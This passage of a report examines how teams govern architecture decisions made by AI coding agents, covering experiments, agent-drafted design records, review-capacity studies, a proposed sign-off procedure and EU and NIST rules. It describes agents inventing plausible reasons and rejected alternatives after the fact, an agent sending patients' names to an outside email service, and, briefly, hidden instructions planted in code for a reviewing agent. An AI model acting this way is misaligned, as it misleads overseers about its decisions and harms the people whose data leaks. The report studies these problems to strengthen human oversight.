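In a baseline test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 built the program three times from a list of features with no architectural guidance. Canedo compared these versions with three that the model built from a description of the architecture in ordinary prose. Another run of Sonnet 4.6 scored the programs from 1 to 10, and an automated checker measured how closely they matched the specification.

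| | Features only | With prose guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence to the architecture | 3.00 | 7.67 |
| Compliance with constraints | 3.00 | 8.00 |
| Completeness | 7.00 | 9.00 |
| Code quality | 7.33 | 9.00 |
| Overall | 5.08 | 8.42 |
| Required web routes present | 100% | 100% |
| Automated compliance score | 96.8% | 100% |

Canedo concludes that architectural guidance improves quality by more than three points, but half of the overall score measures how well the program follows an architecture that the unguided agent had never seen. None of the unguided agent's three programs had an event bus, because it hadn't been asked for one. The code quality score, which depends less on knowing the specification, rose by 1.67 points with guidance. The experiment is good evidence that guidance gets a team the architecture it asks for, but it doesn't show that the architecture was better for the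 purpose. A small program that keeps its data in memory might not need an event bus.

The main experiment compared five ways of writing the same specification:

- ordinary prose
- diagrams with a numbered list of constraints and ADRs
- OpenAPI, a standard format for describing a web service, along with diagrams and constraints
- C4, a notation that shows a system at several levels of detail
- contracts in TypeScript, which are code listing the operations each service must offer, together with rules about imports

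Six models each built the program three times from every version, for 90 runs in total. The format hardly mattered for Sonnet 4.6, whose average scores ranged from 8.33 to 8.50. Its individual runs varied much more, from 7.25 to 9.50. Weaker models depended more on the format. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 5.58 with prose and 7.25 with OpenAPI. Gemini 2.5 Flash built only a third of the 25 required web routes from prose but all of them from the TypeScript contracts. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had its lowest average, 4.50, with the TypeScript contracts.

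Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since each combination had only three runs. All six models are also well behind current ones. If the pattern for strong models holds, a team using a leading agent today would gain little from converting a clear prose description into a special notation. A precise format can still be useful because other programs can read it. For example, an import rule can go straight into a fitness function, without anyone having to interpret a prose sentence first.

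More guidance can lead to worse results. Ghimire and Damian cite a study in which adding structural constraints, such as required layers, cut the share of tests that agents passed by an average of 27 percentage points. Teams should therefore save constraints for decisions where a mistake would have serious consequences.

### Language models as conformance checkers

Many architectural decisions can't be written as import rules, so researchers have tried asking language models whether code follows a decision. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations*, Su, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) tested this on 980 architectural decision records from 109 open-source projects. For each decision, a program retrieved the five pieces of code that seemed most relevant. One model then judged whether the code complied, didn't comply or didn't provide enough evidence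 to tell, and three other models checked its judgement.

The four models' answers were right for 83 to 91% of the 305 decisions that people reviewed. The best model found 88% of the real violations, and 93% of the violations it reported were real. When the code didn't contain enough information to answer the question, the model reported this only 69% of the time and otherwise gave a verdict.

Decisions about infrastructure and deployment accounted for 42% of the 92 cases in which models made mistakes. The researchers had collected files in common programming languages, which probably left out many deployment settings. In ADR 7, for example, a model could detect from the code that the app uses PostgreSQL, but the live copy on a second server, which protects the hospital from a server failure, may appear only in the settings. That part of the decision would be the hardest to check.

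All four models were small (at most 15 billion parameters), so today's leading models may do considerably better. But even a perfect model could not confirm something that isn't in the repository, and correctly reporting that the code follows an ADR does not show that the ADR's decision was sound.

Canedo's experiment suggests using language models alongside ordinary automated checkers, since each missed problems that the other found. In 11 of the 90 runs, the checker found no violations but the model scored compliance with constraints at 5 or below. For example, the model flagged services that bypassed the event bus in ways their imports didn't reveal. In another run, the model gave a perfect 10 to a program with a forbidden import. When GPT-5 rescored 30 of the programs, its overall scores agreed only moderately with the first model's (correlation 0.47). This evidence fits Sharma's approach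 of blocking violations that a checker can establish and issuing warnings for those that depend on a model's judgement.

### A-SAW: agents draft and people approve

The knowledge layer needs someone to write the documents, and architects often lack the time. Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider (2026), in *A-SAW*, give the first draft to an agent. They developed the Agentic Software Architecture Workflow at a large industrial company, where it works as follows:

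1. A developer or architect collects the requirements and other background for a feature in one folder.
2. The agent reads that folder, diagrams of the whole system, a template, and a catalogue that gives every component an official name.
3. It drafts the document and must write "TODO" wherever it lacks information. For each design decision, the template requires at least one alternative and the reason for rejecting it.
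4. An automated check looks for components that aren't in the catalogue and other mechanical errors.
5. The responsible architect and a more senior one review the document, and both must approve it.

Klatt and colleagues compared 19 documents that people had written before the new tools arrived with 13 that the agent produced. A language model scored them on properties such as completeness and consistency. The average score rose from 58% to 89%, and the scores varied less, with the standard deviation falling from 19.2 to 3.8. In 13 pairs where the agent rewrote an existing document, the median improvement was 19 points.

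The comparison favours the agent because it worked from material that people had already collected about finished designs, and the researchers chose features for which that material still existed. The templates and the catalogue also account for some of the gain. The scoring model belonged to the same family as the models that wrote most of the drafts, and the documents had labels showing which ones an agent had produced. Most importantly, the scores measured the documentation, not whether the design decisions were correct.

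Thirteen architects and engineers also tried the workflow, and all said it produced first drafts faster. Checking a draft was slower, and one participant estimated that it would take at least a day to read, understand and correct one. Nine found or suspected at least one error, including a document about the wrong component. The other four had not worked on the feature and had little time to review the draft. Eleven would not accept a document that no person had reviewed, but one warned that people sometimes skip the review when a document looks polished.

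### Whether the recorded reasons are the real ones

An AI-written ADR can also be polished but misleading about why a choice was made. If the to-do app's developer asks for an ADR after the agent has built the app, the agent can easily write that it chose SQLite for simplicity and rejected PostgreSQL because a small project doesn't need a separate server, even if it never considered PostgreSQL. A later reader would think somebody had compared the two databases and might be less likely to question the choice.

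A-SAW's template doesn't prevent this. The agent's drafts got full marks for both reasons and alternatives in 12 of 13 documents, but the agent was describing designs that already existed. The marks show that it can fill in the section convincingly, but not whether it recovered the original reasons from the background material or made up plausible ones.

Konrad and colleagues propose extracting architecture decision records (ADRs) from agents' reasoning traces, the text a model produces while it works on a task. A trace dates from the time of the decision, so it is better evidence than an explanation written a week later. But if the agent picked SQLite by default, the trace may not compare it with any alternatives, and a tool filling in an "alternatives" section might invent them. Asking for the ADR before the code would help more, because a person could still change the decision easily.

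Much of an ADR's value, however, doesn't depend on what led the agent to its choice. People also explain their decisions after making them, and a reason can be sound regardless of who thought of it or when. The hospital can see that "one user, one server" is false in its own case, and someone can measure whether SQLite can save 20 changes per second. A team can therefore ask agents for testable reasons and treat their accounts of how they decided as much less reliable. If nobody compared the options, the most useful entry may be "The agent chose SQLite by default. Nobody has checked whether it meets our needs."

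## Governance by people: review, approval and accountability

Someone who knows what a system is for has to judge whether its design is suitable, especially when nobody has written down the requirements. Agents now produce changes faster than people can review them, so a team has to decide which changes get a person's full attention.

### Review capacity

For *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, Stolze and Strässle (2026) interviewed five software practitioners about how they supervise AI-written code. The chief technology officer of a small team estimated that reviewing an AI-written implementation takes "three to four times as long" as generating it. This estimate compares review time with generation time, not with review time before AI, so the ratio will rise as agents get faster even if review time stays the same.

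Three interviewees described code that looked right and worked but fitted the system badly. One called it "functionally correct, but nobody understands why". An engineering manager could no longer change parts of a system because he couldn't trace how they came to be that way. In one of his projects, AI-written changes built up for months without enough review. When the architectural problems became visible, the team had to discard a substantial feature and rebuild it. He thought the team would have written less code without AI and might have noticed the problems earlier.

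Stolze and Strässle conclude that teams are moving to "layered supervision". Written guidance such as context files steers the agent, automated checks such as fitness functions catch violations, and people judge what the guidance and checks can't cover. The study reports what five people, including Strässle, said about their work. A chief technology officer in the study said that two-thirds of the time went into refining specifications, and that he watched the agent work so he could interrupt it early. He doubted that his team's methods would transfer to older, less consistent systems.

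In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) measured the pressure on reviewers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the pull requests merged per engineer within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers. By April 2026, the average active developer opened 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

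The company's total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. This table applies the reported shares to every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, so the counts are approximate.

| What people did | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed the change and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without a comment | 50 | 145 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 100 |
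| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. Some reviewers may have read changes carefully before approving them without comment, but the data can't show this. The share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by bypassing human review, not by reviewing faster.

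*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source repositories from 224 organisations with AI projects. People typically reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests a few prolific contributors caused much of it. A team with this problem should find out whose changes are going unreviewed before it changes the rules for everyone.

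### Why reverts reveal little about design

At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) did not rise. After an AI-written change, its author was also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature, once the researchers controlled for how busy the author was. They see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures do not capture defects, incidents or maintainability.

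A stable share can also hide a growing number. At April 2026 levels of AI use, the researchers estimate that each developer's reverts had grown 1.4 times and all their pull requests 1.8 times:

change in the share of reverts = 1.4 ÷ 1.8 = 0.78

The share would fall by 22% even though each developer opened 40% more reverts.

Reverts are especially uninformative about architecture. Teams usually revert a change when a fault appears soon and little else depends on the change, as Django's developers did with their one-word database fix. An architectural decision is by definition hard to undo. If the hospital learned after a year that its SQLite database couldn't recover quickly enough, its developers would plan a migration to PostgreSQL. In the company's data, that work would look like a series of features and maintenance tasks.

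Output also rose most in newer repositories, where the design was probably least settled. Adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. A company could assess design quality by counting the migrations, rebuilt features and incidents that it traces to a design decision, and recording how long each took to fix.

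### The case for ending line-by-line review

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that companies should stop requiring human review of every change if people can't keep up with agents. Monperrus says that review exists to find defects, enforce style, spread knowledge and keep a team aware of changes, and that agents can now do all of this at lower cost. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on review, and the benefit shrinks as agents find more of the defects.

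Monperrus considers human review of agent-written code a dead end. A person who reads hundreds of plausible lines will tend to approve them if the tests pass, so the review offers little assurance. Monperrus proposes that an independent agent check each change and that people approve only high-risk changes, new architectural choices and regulated code for which a named person must be accountable. Teams would judge architecture through design documents, ADRs and dedicated reviews. Monperrus says line-by-line review never protected architecture well, citing studies in which reviewers focused mostly on surface defects and style.

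Some of the evidence supports this. Silent approvals became common at the company He and colleagues studied, and participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment failed to fix most of the silent defects. *The End of Code Review* reports no new experiment, and much of its evidence is about agents repairing code, not reviewing it. But agents have kept improving, so the objection that they are too weak to review routine code is becoming less convincing.

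Getting an architectural decision to a design review is harder. In the hospital example, the agent sent patients' names to an outside email service as part of a routine change, so nobody would have written a design document. A person who read the code might have noticed the names, and so might an agent, but only if the agent knew what the tasks contained and what the hospital allowed.

Monperrus would also leave to people any change whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has been given. But a team can't easily identify those changes if nobody has written the requirements down.

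Adding more reviewing agents, as Monperrus suggests, would not solve this. Suppose a project contains 100 bad decisions, and 25 of them are bad because of needs that appear nowhere in the repository. Three independent agents each miss 20% of the other 75 and all of the 25:

missed = 25 + (75 × 0.2³) = 25.6

A fourth agent would catch only about half a decision more, but someone who knew the needs could catch some of the 25. Real agents may do worse than this on the other 75, because models from the same family can share blind spots. Monperrus acknowledges that problem and the risk that an attacker could hide instructions to the reviewing agent in the code.

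The proposal also depends on ADRs and design reviews such as ATAM, which many teams skip. If such a team ended line-by-line review, nobody would be checking its architecture. AI review may not fully relieve the workload either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that its results do not support the idea that AI review eliminates the difficulties caused by the volume of AI-written changes.

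If a team holds design reviews, agents could reasonably take over the review of routine changes. But the team still needs a reliable way to send architectural changes to design review.

### A workable review procedure

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) collects safeguards that reviewers proposed for AI-written pull requests, including evidence suited to the risk, routing of each change to the code's owner, and controls on the queue. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, respondents wanted credible validation and a clearly accountable person behind each AI-written change. A team could turn these ideas into the following procedure, although nobody has tested it as a whole.

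1. The team treats a change as architectural if undoing it after six months of use would take more than a week, or if some of its effects could never be undone. The number of lines doesn't matter, nor does whether an AI wrote them.
2. A script flags any change that adds a database or an outside service, alters stored data or permissions, or changes how modules depend on each other or where the system runs. Developers can flag other changes by hand. The first working version of a new project always gets a review, before it holds real data.
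3. The person responsible for that part of the system signs, along with someone who can speak for the need at stake, such as a security officer. At least one signer must be someone other than the person who prompted the agent. An agent can't sign.
4. The signers need a one-page ADR that states the need, at least one alternative, a drawback and a risk. They also need the result of a trial or measurement aimed at the main risk, and a plan for undoing the change.
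5. When time runs short, the team reduces the release instead of the review. It can leave the feature out, give it to a few users, or build a version that is easier to undo. A manager who overrides this signs an exception with an end date. The team allows no exceptions for effects that it can't undo.

The review of a project's first version is important because the team can still replace SQLite without moving anyone's data.

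The script must not flag too many pull requests. Ten developers who each open 44 pull requests a month produce 440. If the script flags 5% of them and two people spend an hour on each review, the team spends 44 hours a month on reviews, or about 3% of its working time. If it flags 30%, the reviews take 264 hours, or about 17%, and people will probably start to approve changes without thinking. The team should therefore record which triggers lead to a changed decision and drop those that never do.

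Human approval is useful only if the approver has the time and authority to refuse. In the conference discussion that van Heesch and colleagues led, one participant insisted that nobody should be able to say "the AI did it". Another doubted that people would accept one person being accountable for a huge system, and thought that either the AI vendor would have to pay for damage or companies would need enough staff to oversee it. Responsibility for AI-assisted code may already be getting less clear. In a survey of 50 software professionals that Stolze and Strässle used as background, 8 said it had become more diffuse.

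### Two changes under this procedure

The hospital's email feature might take only 15 lines of code. A developer could revert those lines in a minute but could not recall messages already sent, so its effects are hard to reverse. The script flags the change because it adds an outside service. The developer responsible for notifications and the hospital's security officer then have to sign off on it.

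The ADR states that staff need to know when a task is due and that no patient information may leave the hospital. It lists two alternatives to the agent's design: using the hospital's own mail server, or sending a message that says only "You have a task due" with a link. The drawback of the link is that staff must log in to see the task. One risk is that the email service fails during a shift change and nobody notices.

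For the trial, the developer creates a task with an invented patient's name and inspects the email before the app sends it. The email contains the name, so the signers reject the agent's version. If the release is due that afternoon, the team leaves the emails out or uses the link, which the signers can check with one more test message.

Now suppose an agent redesigns the screen that lists tasks, changing 600 lines across nine files. The change doesn't affect stored data, permissions or outside services, and the team could restore the old screen the next day, so the script doesn't flag it. It goes through the usual tests, a review by another agent and a quick look by a developer. If time is short, the hospital can try the screen on one ward.

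If the team had decided by size, it would have studied the screen closely and might have waved the emails through.

The script will still miss some architectural changes, so someone should also examine a random sample of the changes it did not flag. Even if a sample of 60 contains no architectural decisions, the true share could still be as high as about 5%. With 418 unflagged changes a month, that would mean about 20 missed decisions.

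### Training people to question a design

The procedure's requirement for an alternative, a drawback and a risk comes from *Debiasing Architectural Decision-Making*, an experiment by Borowa, Rebouças de Almeida and Wiese with 16 students and 20 practitioners. They recruited pairs of people who had worked on the same system. One member of each pair, chosen at random, attended a workshop of about an hour, while the other took a break. The workshop explained three biases:

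- anchoring, or sticking with the first idea
- confirmation bias, or favouring evidence for what one already believes
- optimism bias, or expecting things to go too well

It also taught participants to list several solutions and to name at least one drawback and one risk of each.

Afterwards, the two members of each pair separately suggested improvements to their system while thinking aloud. A researcher who did not know who had attended the workshop labelled their arguments. On average, 49.9% of the arguments were biased in the group that took a break, compared with 23.1% in the workshop group (*p* = 0.0008). These averages exclude the four pilot practitioners. Workshop participants mentioned alternatives and drawbacks significantly more often. They also mentioned risks more often and showed less confirmation bias, but these differences could have been due to chance.

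Despite their experience, practitioners showed more signs of bias than students, perhaps because they were discussing real systems they had spent years on. In two pairs, the person who attended the workshop made a larger share of biased arguments than their partner. One of these attendees discussed 19 decisions while their partner discussed 9, and the researchers advise against covering too many at once. An agent's first version of an app may contain at least that many decisions, so reviewers might do better to spread them over several sessions.

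Borowa and colleagues acknowledge that any activity might have worked better than a break and that they did not measure lasting effects. Their scoring may also overstate the benefit. They counted a statement as anchoring if it favoured a solution without giving facts or alternatives, so people who had just learned to list alternatives would score better even if their thinking had changed little. The researchers did not measure whether the decisions improved.

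The experiment did not test AI advice, since all the ideas came from the participants. A developer reviewing an agent's work instead starts with a finished proposal, which could act as an anchor. An agent can also fill in the ADR, so a team could ask the signers to write down one alternative and one risk of their own before they read the agent's version.

### What EU law and the NIST framework require

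The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets binding security rules for software and connected devices on the EU market. It has been in force since 10 December 2024, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Cyber Resilience Act* (2024). As adopted, its reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026 and most of its other duties from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must already give an early warning within 24 hours of learning about an actively exploited vulnerability in their product or a severe security incident.

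The Act requires manufacturers to assess a product's cybersecurity risks and take the results into account when they plan, design and develop it. The assessment must consider how and where people will use the product. If a company sold the to-do app to hospitals as a product that the Act covers, it would have to consider what happens when someone steals an account, and it could not justify the thirty-day login token merely by saying that the agent chose it. According to Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements and definitions* (2025), products must also generally come with secure default settings.

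The company must put the risk assessment in its technical documentation and keep the documentation for at least ten years. *Annex VII Content of the Technical Documentation* (2024), Springlex's copy of an annex to the Act, shows that the documentation must also describe the product's design and development. An ADR could supply part of that description. The company must also take care that outside components, including free open-source ones and any packages an agent adds, don't make the product less secure.

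The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act makes manufacturers responsible for the cybersecurity of their products. It defines a manufacturer as a person or organisation that makes a product, or has it made, and markets it under its own name, so a company can't pass these duties to its coding agent. One article covers products that are themselves high-risk AI systems, but the Act has no separate rule for ordinary products whose design an AI chose. Because the requirements are about cybersecurity, a design could comply and still be very hard to change. A hospital that builds an app only for its own staff is probably not placing it on the market, in which case these duties would not apply.

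In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the Secure Software Development Framework, which is voluntary for private organisations. NIST released the final version 1.1 in February 2022. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) is a draft revision, and NIST took comments on it until 30 January 2026. In April 2026, the draft was still the latest news on NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF* page.

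The draft calls for organisations to document the security requirements that their software must meet. It suggests, for example, setting risk-based rules for architecture and comparing the risks of different languages, environments and deployment methods. It also suggests appointing a leader who is accountable for releases, recording approvals, rejections and exception requests, and regularly reviewing approved exceptions. These reviews would suit the signed exceptions in the procedure above.

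These recommendations apply to a design whether a person or an agent chose it, but they do not specifically address agents' choices. NIST's companion document on AI adds recommendations on developing AI models, not on using AI to design ordinary software.

Booth and colleagues suggest that the owner of a piece of code should review and approve all changes that other people make to it. But if the owner prompts an agent and submits the result from their own account, the change may count as the owner's work and need no review from anyone else. A team can prevent this by requiring a second person to approve any architectural change that an agent wrote, even when the code's owner submitted it.
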